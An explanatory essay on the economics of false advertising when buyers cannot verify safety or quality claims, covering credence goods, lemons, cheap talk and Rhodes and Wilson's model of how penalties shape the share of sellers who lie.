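# Misleading safety and quality claims when buyers cannot verify them

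## What a rational buyer makes of a claim that cannot be checked

Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do, and many of their claims are unverifiable, meaning that buyers cannot check them before buying. Some of these claims are false. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) mentions that Dannon paid $21 million to 39 American states after misleading consumers about the health benefits of its Activia yoghurt, and that Skechers paid $40 million after wrongly telling customers that its toning shoes helped with weight loss. Developers of artificial intelligence also make unverifiable claims when they publish statements about the risks of their models. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such claims mislead people and what eliminates the false ones.

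Shoppers know that a company with a bad product can print the same claim on the box as a company with a good one. The claim should therefore have no effect on them, and it is hard to see why a company would risk a fine to print it. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, remarked that deception takes both an untrue statement and "somebody ready to be misled by that statement". He argued that sellers would gain most from deceiving buyers in the situations where buyers have the least reason to believe them. Anyone who looks only at sellers' motives will therefore overestimate how much deception there is.

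Nelson had in mind a rational buyer, which in economics means someone who knows roughly how common bad products are and what sellers gain by lying, and draws the correct conclusion from both. Many real people are naive buyers, who take claims at face value. The rational buyer is the more interesting case, because if a false claim can mislead even this person, teaching the public to be sceptical will not solve the problem.

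### What buyers can find out, and when

How far a seller can mislead a buyer depends on when the buyer discovers the truth. Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only afterwards (the taste of a brand of canned tuna). Lying about a search quality gains a seller very little, since the customer can look at the dress and leave. Nelson allowed for a little exaggeration, about as large as the cost of the trip to the shop, because a customer who has already made the trip will accept a slight disappointment.

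With experience qualities, the buyer's main way to punish a false claim is to not buy again, which is enough to deter some false claims. Nelson's example is the claim that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs. Its maker would gain little by lying about this, because disappointed customers would not return, and if stomach remedies sell, the maker can produce one. But a buyer learns nothing from the claim that Pepto-Bismol is the *most soothing* remedy, because the maker of the least soothing one would want to say the same. Nelson advised buyers to believe advertising claims about what a product is for and to ignore claims about how well it works.

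Nelson also had some evidence. In the first half of 1965, the US Federal Trade Commission found 58 advertisements deceptive about product quality, and all 58 concerned experience qualities. This fits his argument, but the count covers only cases the agency pursued, under a standard of deception that he found unsatisfactory. His experience category was also very wide, because it included everything a buyer cannot determine before purchase, even things the buyer will never determine.

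Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term "credence" for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers in such markets still worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

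Safety against rare harms is nearly always a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Suppose that a dangerous version of an appliance seriously injures one owner in 1,000 each year, and a safe version one in 100,000. After ten years, about 99 in 100 owners of the dangerous version and nearly all owners of the safe one will have had no injury. An owner who has gone ten years without an injury has therefore learned almost nothing about which version they own. Somebody with the accident records of a million owners of each version could easily tell them apart, since there would be about 1,000 injuries a year with one and 10 with the other, but a single buyer has only one record. Nelson relied on buyers to punish false claims by not buying again, which does not work here because the buyer never finds out that there is anything to punish. Rubin (2008), reviewing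 the economics of deceptive advertising, accordingly concluded that deception is most likely, and does most harm, with credence goods.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show that suspicion alone can do a great deal of damage. "Lemon" is an American term for a bad used car.

In his example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows the quality, so all cars must sell at the same price. If that price is 1, owners keep the cars that are worth more than 1 to them. The cars still on offer range in quality from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining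 cars also withdraw, average quality drops to 0.375, and a buyer values a car at only about 0.56. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which buyers value at 3*p*/4, so no car sells.

The total collapse depends on the example's numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, the average car would be worth its price and the market would survive. Akerlof said he chose the car market because it is easy to understand, not because it is realistic. The more durable lesson is that buyers and sellers can both lose even when no one is cheated. Buyers in the example expect bad cars and don't buy, so both sides miss trades that would have produced an average gain of half a unit per car. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out of existence as well as what cheats take from their customers.

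The owners in this example say nothing about their cars, but the result would be the same if every owner called his car a good one.

### Discounting a claim

Buyers can discount a claim, giving it some weight without fully believing it, because sellers of bad products may make it too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the size of the discount.

Take 1,000 products, of which 500 are safe, and suppose that every seller of a safe product claims safety. If the 500 sellers of unsafe products all make the same claim, a buyer who hears it could be dealing with any of the 1,000, and her belief that the product is safe stays at 50%. Now suppose that only one in five of the sellers of unsafe products lies. The claim then comes from 600 sellers, 500 of them truthful, and her belief after hearing it should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. In general, if *s* is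 the share of safe products and *y* is the lying share (the probability that the seller of a bad product claims that it is good), then

belief after the claim = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *y*).

The same claim can deserve very different amounts of trust in different markets, as this table of results from the formula illustrates:

| Share of products that are safe | Nobody lies | 20% of unsafe sellers lie | 50% lie | All lie |
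|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A little lying is enough to make a safety claim unconvincing when safe products are scarce. If nearly all products are safe, buyers can still believe sellers who lie at every opportunity, but that belief rests entirely on the market's good record. By the same rule, ten years of using the appliance without incident raise an owner's belief that it is the safe version from 50% to 50.2%.

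The reasoning so far takes the share of sellers who lie as given. But that share depends on what sellers gain by lying, which depends on what buyers believe.

### Cheap talk

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes two ways economists have mostly studied this kind of communication. In one group of models, a seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever he says. This leads to unravelling, in which buyers read silence as bad news and every seller with provable quality discloses it. The other group models cheap talk, where claims cost the same whether they are true or false.

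A claim that cannot be checked can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and a candidate, Sally, who knows her own ability. If a talented Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less talented Sally miserable in the hard one, the company can just ask her, because a mistake would hurt her too and she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is talented either way, and her claim carries no information. In their example, the company then gives her the easy job, which is the better choice when it knows nothing about her ability. A talented Sally loses out, much as the owner of a good car does in Akerlof's market.

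Nelson's stomach remedy fits the same pattern. The statement of what the product is for resembles the first version of Sally's story, since a maker wants customers who will be satisfied and come back. "Most soothing" and "safe" resemble the second version, since every seller wants buyers to believe such claims, and wants it just as much when they are false.

Farrell and Rabin also consider cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate a little but not a lot. Some rough information gets through, but less as the interests of the two sides diverge. They think that sensible listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The seller of a credence good has an obvious reason to want buyers to believe a safety claim, whether or not it is true.

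### Three ways it can end

In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour on its own, and buyers' beliefs match what sellers do. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the standard definitions. Three outcomes matter for quality claims.

In a separating equilibrium, good and bad sellers behave differently, so buyers can tell them apart. This lasts only if bad sellers don't want to imitate good ones. Sobel gives the example of the diploma on a doctor's wall, which patients can reasonably trust because the penalties for misrepresenting credentials are large. Claims that carry no expense or risk of penalty cannot separate good sellers from bad when every seller wants buyers to believe the same thing. Signals that can separate them are often wasteful. In the standard model, a high-quality seller has to spend money to set himself apart, and he ends up worse off than if buyers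 had known the truth.

In a pooling equilibrium, good and bad sellers behave alike, so buyers learn nothing. Sobel's explanation of why pooling holds together also partly explains why sellers bother to lie. Suppose that every seller says "safe" and that buyers ignore the claim but would treat a seller who omitted it as the worst kind. Then no seller dares to drop the word, although it gives him no advantage over his competitors. This suspicion of silence is an assumption that buyers never get to test, because every seller makes the claim. The theory allows many equilibria and often does not determine which one a real market will reach.

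A semi-pooling equilibrium lies between these two. Bad sellers lie only some of the time, so a claim is informative but not fully reliable. The 83% in the example above comes from such a market, but nothing described so far would keep it stable. If claiming safety wins customers and carries no penalty, the four in five sellers of unsafe products who were honest will start lying too, and buyers' belief will fall back to 50%. Something must offset the gain from lying, so that a bad seller does no better by lying than by admitting the truth. In Rhodes and Wilson's model this is the expected penalty, which is the chance that a false claim is caught times the seller's loss when it is. A very small penalty gives pooling, a large one gives separation, and a moderate one gives semi-pooling.

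Nelson had already argued, without a formal model, that a law against false claims can make deception profitable. If the authorities enforce a law against false labels on the fabric content of clothing reasonably well, most labels will be correct and buyers will trust them. That trust makes it profitable for some manufacturer to mislabel. Without the law, the labels might be worse, but they would deceive few people because buyers wouldn't rely on them.

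### Two senses in which a false claim persists

A complaint that false claims persist can mean that sellers keep making them though nobody believes them, as under pooling, or that the claims still make buyers more confident in a product than they should be, as under semi-pooling. A regulator who counts false statements will find more under pooling, where all 500 unsafe sellers lie, than under semi-pooling, where 100 do. But the lies mislead buyers only under semi-pooling, where a buyer who hears one raises their estimate of the chance that the product is safe from 50% to 83%.

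*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, which one can identify without knowing how the audience reacts. It defines deception as leading the audience to incorrect beliefs, which is impossible if the audience ignores what it hears. Lies therefore need not deceive, and both lying and deception can occur in equilibrium with rational listeners.

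Whether an unsafe seller's claim deceives a buyer depends on which belief we compare hers with. Under pooling, where safe and unsafe sellers make the same claim, a buyer who ends up with an unsafe product thought too well of it, since she gave it a 50% chance of being safe. But she believed that before anyone spoke to her, so it makes sense to blame her ignorance and not the claim. Sobel instead compares her belief with what she would have believed after a different message. By that standard, the unsafe seller deceives her if she would have taken silence as a sign that the product was unsafe, because his claim keeps her at 50% when silence would have brought her close to the truth. If silence would also have left her at 50%, he lies without deceiving her. Her prior belief is the more useful comparison for judging whether claims inflate demand.

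### Wrong about one product, right on average

A rational buyer who knows that some sellers lie can still end up believing a lie. When one unsafe seller in five lies, 600 of the 1,000 products carry the claim, and 500 of those are safe. Buyers therefore give each of the 600 an 83% chance of being safe, which is correct for the group. But they rate the 100 unsafe products 83 points too high and the 500 safe ones about 17 points too low, and these errors cancel exactly. If prices follow beliefs, buyers as a group pay what the products are worth, and the liars' extra income comes out of what honest sellers should have earned.

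*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that Bayes' rule requires only that people's beliefs after receiving information average out to the beliefs they held before. In its example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants it incriminates 60, half of them innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still cannot do better with the evidence she gets.

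A buyer can be in a similar position to the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Suppose half of all products are safe, all the safe ones carry a safety claim, and she buys only if she is at least 80% sure that a product is safe. With no information she buys nothing. If one in five unsafe products also carries the claim, she buys whatever carries it, and one purchase in six is unsafe. That share of unsafe products could rise to one in four before she stopped buying. The comparison is limited because the prosecutor in the example commits himself to an investigation in advance and must report its result truthfully, while a seller has no such obligations unless someone else imposes them.

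The guarantee also fails if buyers misjudge how many sellers lie. If they think that one unsafe seller in five lies when all of them do, they will put the chance that a safety claim is true at 83% when it is 50%, with no underestimates to offset the error. Buyers of canned tuna would soon notice that claims were false more often than they expected. Buyers of a credence good do not learn which claims were false, so their own purchases will not correct the estimate.

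## How false claims survive with one seller and rational buyers

In Rhodes and Wilson's 2018 model (*RAND Journal of Economics*), only the expected penalty (φ in the formulas below) keeps some sellers of bad products from lying. The model has no rival sellers and buyers purchase only once, so a liar has no competitor to expose him and no repeat business to lose. Buyers are fully rational, but false claims survive unless the penalty is large, and over a middle range of penalties buyers partly believe them.

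### The players and the order of play

A single seller has a product whose quality is high (*H*) with probability *s* and low (*L*) otherwise. Both versions cost the same to make, and Rhodes and Wilson set that cost to zero for simplicity. Each of the many buyers wants at most one unit and values it at its quality plus her taste for it. If tastes run from 0 to 1, for instance, a product of quality 0.5 is worth between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the buyer. The seller knows how tastes vary across the population but not any particular buyer's taste, so it charges everyone the same price.

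The game has four stages. First, a policymaker announces the penalty. The seller then learns his product's quality, sets a price and claims, at no cost, that the quality is high or low. Buyers, who know φ and *s* but not the quality, see the price and the claim and decide whether to buy. Finally, the policymaker checks the claim and penalises a low-quality seller who claimed high quality.

Rhodes and Wilson think their model applies to markets where buyers cannot check claims, or can do so only after a long time. Each buyer in the model buys only once, so it doesn't matter whether she ever finds out what she bought. The model therefore covers credence goods, as long as the policymaker can find out whether the claims are true.

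Games of this kind usually have many equilibria, because Bayes' rule determines what buyers should conclude only from combinations of price and claim that some seller actually uses. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that any belief is admissible in a situation that never comes up in equilibrium. If buyers would take every unfamiliar price as a sign of low quality, no seller will risk charging one, so very different prices can become the customary price.

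Rhodes and Wilson therefore add two restrictions. They assume that a high-quality seller always claims high quality, which is natural because the claim costs him nothing and cannot get him punished. They also assume that buyers who hear a high-quality claim infer nothing more about quality from the price. They argue that both versions cost the same to make, so if a high-quality seller tried to prove his quality with an unusual price, a low-quality seller could copy it at no extra cost. They add that in some firms one department might write the advertisement while another sets the price without knowing the quality. Under these restrictions, each penalty level has exactly one equilibrium outcome.

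### What a lie earns

π\*(*q*) is the most a seller can earn when buyers believe his product has quality *q*. A low-quality seller who tells the truth earns π\*(*L*). His earnings from lying would depend on how much buyers believe claims of high quality, which depends on how many other low-quality sellers lie.

Suppose first that all of them do. The claim then carries no information, and buyers expect average quality, q̄ = *sH* + (1 − *s*)*L*. A liar earns π\*(q̄), which is still more than π\*(*L*), because it is better to pass for average than to admit to being bad. His gain from lying is

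φ1 = π\*(q̄) − π\*(*L*).

Now suppose that no low-quality seller lies. Buyers believe every claim, and a seller who broke ranks would earn as much as if his product were good. His gain would be

φ0 = π\*(*H*) − π\*(*L*).

The second gain is larger because a lie earns the seller more when buyers believe it. If φ is at or below φ1, lying is profitable even when buyers disregard the claim, so every low-quality seller lies and the result is pooling. If φ is at or above φ0, lying is unprofitable even when buyers believe every claim, so no seller lies and the result is separation.

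Between φ1 and φ0, neither of these outcomes can last. If every low-quality seller lied, the claim would be worth too little to justify the penalty, and some would go back to telling the truth. If none lied, the claim would be so credible that lying would pay. The market settles where a low-quality seller earns the same either way:

π\*(*e*) − φ = π\*(*L*), where *e* = (*sH* + (1 − *s*)*yL*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*y*).

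Here *e* is the quality that buyers expect after hearing a high-quality claim, *y* is the lying share, and y\* is the value of *y* that solves the equation. If a single seller lies with probability one half, this means that across 1,000 separate markets, each with its own monopolist, half of the sellers with low-quality products would lie.

False claims raise buyers' beliefs about quality only in this middle range, where the equilibrium is semi-pooling. Because some low-quality sellers tell the truth, buyers have good reason to think better of any product that carries the claim, which helps sellers who lie as much as those whose claims are true.

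### The example in numbers

Rhodes and Wilson give an example in which buyers' tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and quality is equally likely to be low (0) or high (1.5). They report the share of lying that is best for buyers and the percentage differences in what buyers gain. The other figures here are calculated from their formulas.

When buyers believe that quality is *q*, with *q* below 1, the most profitable price is (1 + *q*)/2. A fraction (1 + *q*)/2 of buyers purchase at that price, so profit is (1 + *q*)²/4. When *q* is 1 or more, the most profitable price is *q*, which is the most the least keen buyer will pay, so everybody buys.

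An honest low-quality seller charges 0.5, sells to half of the buyers and earns 0.25. If all buyers believe the seller's quality is high, it charges 1.5, sells to all of them and earns 1.5. If they expect average quality, 0.75, it charges 0.875 and earns about 0.766. The threshold φ1 is therefore 0.766 − 0.25, or about 0.516, and φ0 is 1.5 − 0.25, or 1.25.

A penalty of 0.75 is more than a lie would earn if buyers ignored it, but less than it would earn if they fully believed it. At this penalty, a liar ends up with the same 0.25 as an honest low-quality seller only if he earns 1 before the penalty, which requires buyers to expect a quality of 1. Since high quality is worth 1.5 and low quality nothing, buyers expect 1 when two-thirds of the claims are true. In 1,000 markets, 500 sellers have a good product and truthfully say so. For two-thirds of the claims to be true, 250 of the 500 low-quality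 sellers, or half, must lie. All 750 sellers who claim high quality charge 1, and the 250 honest low-quality sellers charge 0.5.

The following table gives the results for other penalties. The last column shows buyer surplus, which is what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay for it, averaged over all buyers in all markets.

| Expected penalty φ | Lying share | Chance that a claim is true | Price after a claim | Buyer surplus |
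|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.516 or less | 100% | 50% | 0.875 | 0.383 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 56% | 0.92 | 0.392 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 67% | 1.00 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 1.25 | 0.350 |
| 1.25 or more | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.3125 |

A penalty of 1 would thus hold the lying share at the one in five that the earlier example of discounting took as given.

In the middle range, the penalty determines how credible a claim is, and the share of low-quality sellers who lie adjusts to match. If only one product in ten were good and φ were still 0.75, a claim would again be true two times in three, because only one in 18 low-quality sellers would lie. If nine products in ten were good, φ1 would rise to 1.10 and all low-quality sellers would lie. Lies are therefore hardest to deter in markets where buyers have the most reason to be trusting. *Deceptive Advertising and Consumer Verification*, which models buyers who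 can search for evidence themselves, similarly shows that a monopolist with a low-quality product has a stronger incentive to deceive when buyers initially have a favourable opinion of the product.

All of this assumes that a lie is profitable only because buyers believe it, but some sellers have another reason to look good. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models the ratings that products display. In the model, a five-star rating can earn the seller a separate reward, which he may keep receiving even when informed buyers are suspicious of five stars. In such a market, buyers' scepticism does less to limit false claims.

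### The persuasion effect and the price effect

Surprisingly, the table shows that buyers do best when half of the low-quality sellers lie. Their surplus is then 30% higher than when nobody lies and about 6% higher than when every low-quality seller lies.

Rhodes and Wilson explain this with two effects that affect buyers in opposite ways. Through the persuasion effect, more buyers hear a false claim and pay too much for a bad product, which some of them would not otherwise have bought. Through the price effect, buyers trust every claim of high quality less as false claims become more common, so a monopolist with a good product has to charge less for it.

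Both effects show up when we compare the 1,000 markets under a penalty of 0.75 with the same markets when nobody lies. In the 500 markets with a good product, the price drops from 1.5 to 1 and everyone still buys, so the average buyer gains 0.5. In the 250 markets where the seller lies, the average buyer pays 1 for a product worth 0.5 to her and loses 0.5. She would have had a surplus of 0.125 from an honest low-quality seller, so she is worse off by 0.625. Nothing changes in the remaining 250 markets. The gains total 250 and the losses about 156, so buyers are better off by about 0.094 per market.

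Buyers as a group gain from this, though those who believed a lie do not. Most of the gain is money that honest sellers of good products lose. Such a seller earns 1 instead of 1.5, because buyers cannot distinguish him from the liars. Liars gain nothing, since the penalty takes away everything the lie brings in. A seller who had to choose the penalty before learning the quality of his own product would choose one large enough to eliminate lying, which would give him an expected profit of 0.875, compared with 0.625 at φ = 0.75. Rhodes and Wilson conclude that an industry regulating its own advertising might be stricter than its customers would like, if it could commit to enforcing the rules.

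More lying stops helping buyers once a high-quality claim leads them to expect quality below 1. Above that level, the seller serves everybody, and any fall in expected quality lowers the price by the same amount. Below it, a fall of 0.1 in expected quality lowers the price by only 0.05, and the least keen buyers stop buying. The persuasion effect then outweighs the price effect. For the same reason, buyers in this example would do best with no false claims if high quality were worth 1 or less. As the value of high quality rises from 1 to 2, the lying share that is best for buyers rises from 0 to 1.

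Rhodes and Wilson show that the balance of the two effects behaves in much the same way for many common distributions of taste, including the normal, so the result does not depend on tastes being spread evenly. Some lying is more likely to help buyers when both versions of the product are fairly good and most products are of the better kind. If all buyers have the same taste, however, the monopolist charges them the full value they expect, so their surplus is zero and lying neither helps nor harms them on average.

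The price effect also requires buyers to discount claims correctly. If buyers in the example were naive and the penalty were 0.75, every low-quality seller would lie, everybody would pay 1.5, and buyer surplus would be −0.25. The price of good products would not fall, because nobody would doubt them.

Rhodes and Wilson measure society's gain by adding the seller's profit to buyer surplus and treating the fine as money that the public receives. In the example, this total is 1.188 when nobody lies and 1.219 when half of the low-quality sellers do. Lying raises the total because a monopolist with a low-quality product sells too little of it, and a lie increases his sales. But the increase is only 0.031, while the fines amount to 0.188, so it would disappear if legal costs or other waste used up more than a sixth of the fines.

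Rhodes and Wilson suggest that a fine of 6 million Australian dollars for the maker of Nurofen may have been about right. The company had marketed four painkillers for specific kinds of pain and sold them at twice the price of its ordinary product, which was effectively identical. This brought in an estimated 45 million. On its own, a fine this small compared with the gain would leave a seller much better off lying, so in the model it would lead to pooling. A fine that low suits buyers only if the average product is good enough that stronger deterrence would not help them. Rhodes and Wilson mention the lack of physical harm, which makes this more plausible but does not establish it.

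### When the low-quality product does harm

In the example, low quality means only that the product is mediocre and overpriced, and selling it is a mild form of deception. Low quality can also be negative in the model, meaning that the product harms the people who use it.

Move *L* from 0 to −2 and leave the rest of the example as it was. Even the keenest buyer now values the low-quality product at −1, and an honest seller of it would have no customers. Rhodes and Wilson give a formula for the lying share that is best for buyers:

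y\* = (*H* − q\*)*s* / ((*H* − q\*)*s* + q\* − q̄).

The expected quality above which more lying helps buyers is q\*, which equals 1 in this example for either value of *L*. When *L* is 0, average quality is 0.75 and the formula gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or one half. When *L* is −2, average quality is −0.25 and the formula gives 0.25/(0.25 + 1.25), or one sixth. These figures and the others for the harmful product are calculated from the formulas; Rhodes and Wilson do not report them.

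The lying share that maximizes buyer surplus falls from one half to one sixth. At one sixth, buyers in the 500 markets with good products save 0.5 each, a total of 250. In the 83 markets where the seller lies, buyers lose an average of 2.5, a total of about 208. Buyer surplus is 0.292, compared with 0.25 when nobody lies. If the policymaker instead permitted the share of one half that suited buyers of the mediocre product, surplus would be 0.167.

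The calculation implies that buyers should want someone to sell them a product that hurts every person who uses it, which is hard to accept. It gives this result because it counts a discount for some buyers as compensation for injury to others. Total welfare, which also includes the seller's profit and the fine, does not support tolerating false claims here. It is 1 when nobody lies and 0.875 when one low-quality seller in six does, because each unit that a liar sells destroys value. In this example, total welfare favours some lying only if low quality is above about −0.33.

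Other versions of the model support stricter policy toward harmful products even when only buyers' interests count. With an even spread of tastes, the threshold q\* stays at 1 however bad the low-quality product is. With a normal distribution, q\* rises as the product gets worse, and if the harm is great enough, buyers do best when nobody lies. Rhodes and Wilson also consider buyers who differ in how much they care about quality. In that version, under certain conditions on demand, the best policy for buyers eliminates lying if the low-quality product is bad enough. When there are many quality levels instead of two, the policymaker should tolerate exaggeration by sellers whose products are nearly the best and deter sellers of the worst products from lying.

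The model does not count harm to third parties, people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as pedestrians whom a car with bad brakes may hit. Counting this harm can reverse the result even for the mediocre product. At a lying share of one half, sellers sell 0.125 more units of it per market than with no lying. Damage to third parties of 0.25 per unit would cancel the gain in total welfare, and damage of 0.75 per unit would also cancel the gain to buyers.

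The model also treats a product's harm as fixed, although careful users can often reduce it. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Product Safety and Liability with Deceptive Advertising and Moral Hazard*, study buyers who choose how careful to be. Under one liability rule, low-quality firms tend to advertise deceptively, and their customers overestimate the product and take less care. Rhodes and Wilson's persuasion effect includes overpaying and buying too much, but not accidents that happen because a false safety claim made people less careful.

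### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

The results so far assume that buyers learn nothing from the price once they have heard the claim. Without that restriction, different outcomes are possible at the same penalty. In the original example, with *L* at 0 and φ at 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which good sellers charge 2 and sell to half of the buyers, and nobody lies. A liar who copied them would take in 1, pay the penalty and keep 0.25, the same as he earns by being honest. In another equilibrium without lies, good sellers charge 1 and sell to everyone. By the model's formulas, buyer surplus is 0.125 in the first and 0.563 in the second, compared with 0.406 in the equilibrium that Rhodes and Wilson chose. In both cases, buyers would take other prices as a sign of low quality, so sellers keep to the customary price.

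Both types of seller earn the same in all three of these equilibria, so their interests don't help predict which one will occur. Economists often rule out some equilibria by adding criteria for which beliefs are reasonable, but these criteria help little here, because charging any price that a good seller might use as proof of quality would cost a bad seller the same.

That changes if high quality costs even slightly more to produce. A good seller then loses less from a missed sale than a bad one does, because he avoids the higher production cost, so a high price becomes a believable sign of quality. Under one standard criterion, D1, buyers should attribute a surprising move to, roughly, the type of seller most inclined to make it. D1 selects an equilibrium in which no low-quality seller lies, whatever the penalty. A different criterion rejects any equilibrium if another would leave one type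 of seller better off and neither worse off. As the cost difference becomes very small, this second criterion selects pooling at penalties below φ1 and honesty at penalties above it, with good sellers charging too much between φ1 and φ0. Neither criterion selects the outcome in which some low-quality sellers lie and buyers partly believe them, although it remains a possible equilibrium if the cost difference is small.

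Rhodes and Wilson set aside the D1 outcome because it contains no false advertising and so cannot explain why false advertising exists. That is a fair reason to prefer their equilibrium, but it means their model shows that false claims can mislead rational buyers without independently predicting that they will.

Daughety and Reinganum (1997), in *Everybody Out of the Pool*, modelled sellers who signal the safety of their products through both price and safety claims, and examined how punitive damages can lead them to reveal the truth. Their follow-up, *A Note on Multiple Equilibria and Punitive Damages Rules* (1998), describes two types of equilibrium in which sellers do so. In one, prices are the same as they would be if buyers knew how safe the product was, and in the other, the quantities sold are the same.

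Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, note that Rhodes and Wilson assume that production costs are equal and that buyers' beliefs do not depend on price. In Janssen and Roy's model, two sellers compete and high quality costs more to produce. Under the D1 criterion, low-quality sellers in this model do not make false claims, but such claims can reappear if production costs are equal or a weaker criterion is used.

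Whether it is reasonable to assume that good and bad products cost the same to make depends on what makes a product good. Stronger steel raises the cost of every car, so a price too low to cover it may reveal that a car is bad. Better testing or design can cost a lot once and add almost nothing to the cost of each further unit. Rhodes and Wilson's assumption fits this second kind of quality better, and buyers of such products can learn less from the price.

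Their policy conclusion still partly holds after the change in costs. If price signalling rules out the middle range, a policymaker who cares about buyers has to choose between eliminating false claims and letting every low-quality seller make them. Buyers of the mediocre product would still prefer that every low-quality seller make false claims, which gives them a surplus of 0.383, against 0.3125 if the claims are eliminated. For the harmful product, the surplus is about 0.07 with the false claims and 0.25 without them, so buyers would prefer to eliminate them.

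### When the seller chooses the quality

So far, chance has determined a seller's quality. In an extension by Rhodes and Wilson, each seller starts with low quality and decides whether to pay for an upgrade. The cost of upgrading varies between sellers, and buyers cannot see who has upgraded.

When some low-quality sellers lie, a good seller and a liar charge the same price and sell the same amount, but the liar also pays the penalty φ. A good seller therefore earns exactly φ more than a bad one, and a seller upgrades only if doing so costs less than φ. With no penalty, high quality earns nothing extra, so no seller pays to upgrade and every product on the market is bad. False claims can thus harm even buyers who never hear one, because sellers make fewer good products. Once φ reaches φ0, quality earns its full value, and a higher penalty adds no further incentive to upgrade.

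A higher penalty never increases the lying share when quality is fixed, but it can when sellers choose quality. More of them then upgrade, and with more good products on sale, buyers trust claims more. If trust grows fast enough, lying becomes more attractive to the remaining low-quality sellers despite the higher penalty. Rhodes and Wilson regard this result as an even stronger version of Nelson's suggestion that enforcement could make false advertising more credible and so more tempting.

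An illustration with the same qualities and tastes as before shows how it can happen. Suppose that a fifth of sellers can upgrade for less than 0.6 and half can do so for less than 0.75. These costs are invented for the purpose, and the results are arithmetic from the model:

| | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Good products per 1,000 markets | 200 | 500 |
| Share of low-quality sellers who lie | 19% | 50% |
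| False claims per 1,000 markets | about 156 | 250 |
| Chance that a claim is true | 56% | 67% |
| Buyer surplus | 0.23 | 0.41 |

With the higher penalty, claims are more reliable and buyers are much better off, mainly because there are more good products to buy. But there are also more false claims, and low-quality sellers lie more often, so judging the penalty by either measure would wrongly suggest that it had backfired.

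A policymaker who cares about buyers should therefore always set some penalty when sellers choose their quality, and Rhodes and Wilson show that the best penalty is at least as high as it would be if quality were fixed. That penalty may still be too low to eliminate lying. Raising it the rest of the way to φ0 prevents the remaining lies, but also lets the makers of good products charge their full monopoly price. Buyers get little in return if very few sellers have upgrade costs close to φ0, because almost every seller that a penalty could persuade to upgrade will already have done so.

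## What changes when sellers compete

Competition does not reliably eliminate false claims, even though sellers have a strong incentive to expose a rival's lies. The American Marketing Association's *Battling Deceptive Pricing* (2023) reports that fictitious discounts have multiplied as American retail has become more competitive, although the US Federal Trade Commission once expected competition to discourage them. Exposing a lie is even harder when quality is hidden, because buyers cannot check the rival's word either. Competition does affect prices, however, and some economists argue that buyers can gain when regulators tolerate false claims.

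### One good seller and one bad one

Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino (2015), in *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers*, model two sellers and a buyer who wants a single unit. One product is good and worth *H* to her, and the other is bad and worth *L*. Both cost nothing to make. She knows there is one of each but cannot tell which is which. Each seller sets a price and may claim that his product is good. The seller of the bad product faces an expected penalty φ for a false claim, but only if she buys from him.

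Suppose the good product is worth 4 to the buyer and the bad one 2, so the quality gap, Δ = *H* − *L*, is 2. If the penalty is large enough to keep the bad seller from imitating the good one, their prices differ and the buyer can tell them apart. Competition pushes the bad product's price down to zero, so the buyer would gain 2 from taking it. The good seller can then charge the whole quality gap of 2, and he does. The buyer gains 4 − 2 = 2 from his product, which is no more than she would gain from the free bad one.

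If both sellers instead charge the same price *p* and both claim to be good, she must choose at random. On average she gets a product worth 3, so her expected gain is 3 − *p*. This is more than the 2 she gains in the separating outcome whenever the price is below 1, which is half the quality gap. At a price of zero, she loses 1 in expected quality but saves 2 on the price.

The sellers lose more than the buyer gains. When prices reveal quality, she always gets the product worth 4, and she and the sellers share that value. When prices don't reveal quality, the product she gets is worth only 3 on average. With a single seller, false claims could raise total welfare by increasing his sales, but here the buyer buys either way, so deception can only lead her to buy from the wrong seller.

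### Why deception requires equal prices

If the two sellers charge different prices in equilibrium, a rational buyer can tell from the prices which product is which and doesn't need the sellers' claims. The bad seller may still claim to be good, since he sells nothing and so pays no penalty, but the buyer isn't deceived. He can deceive her only by charging the same price as the good seller.

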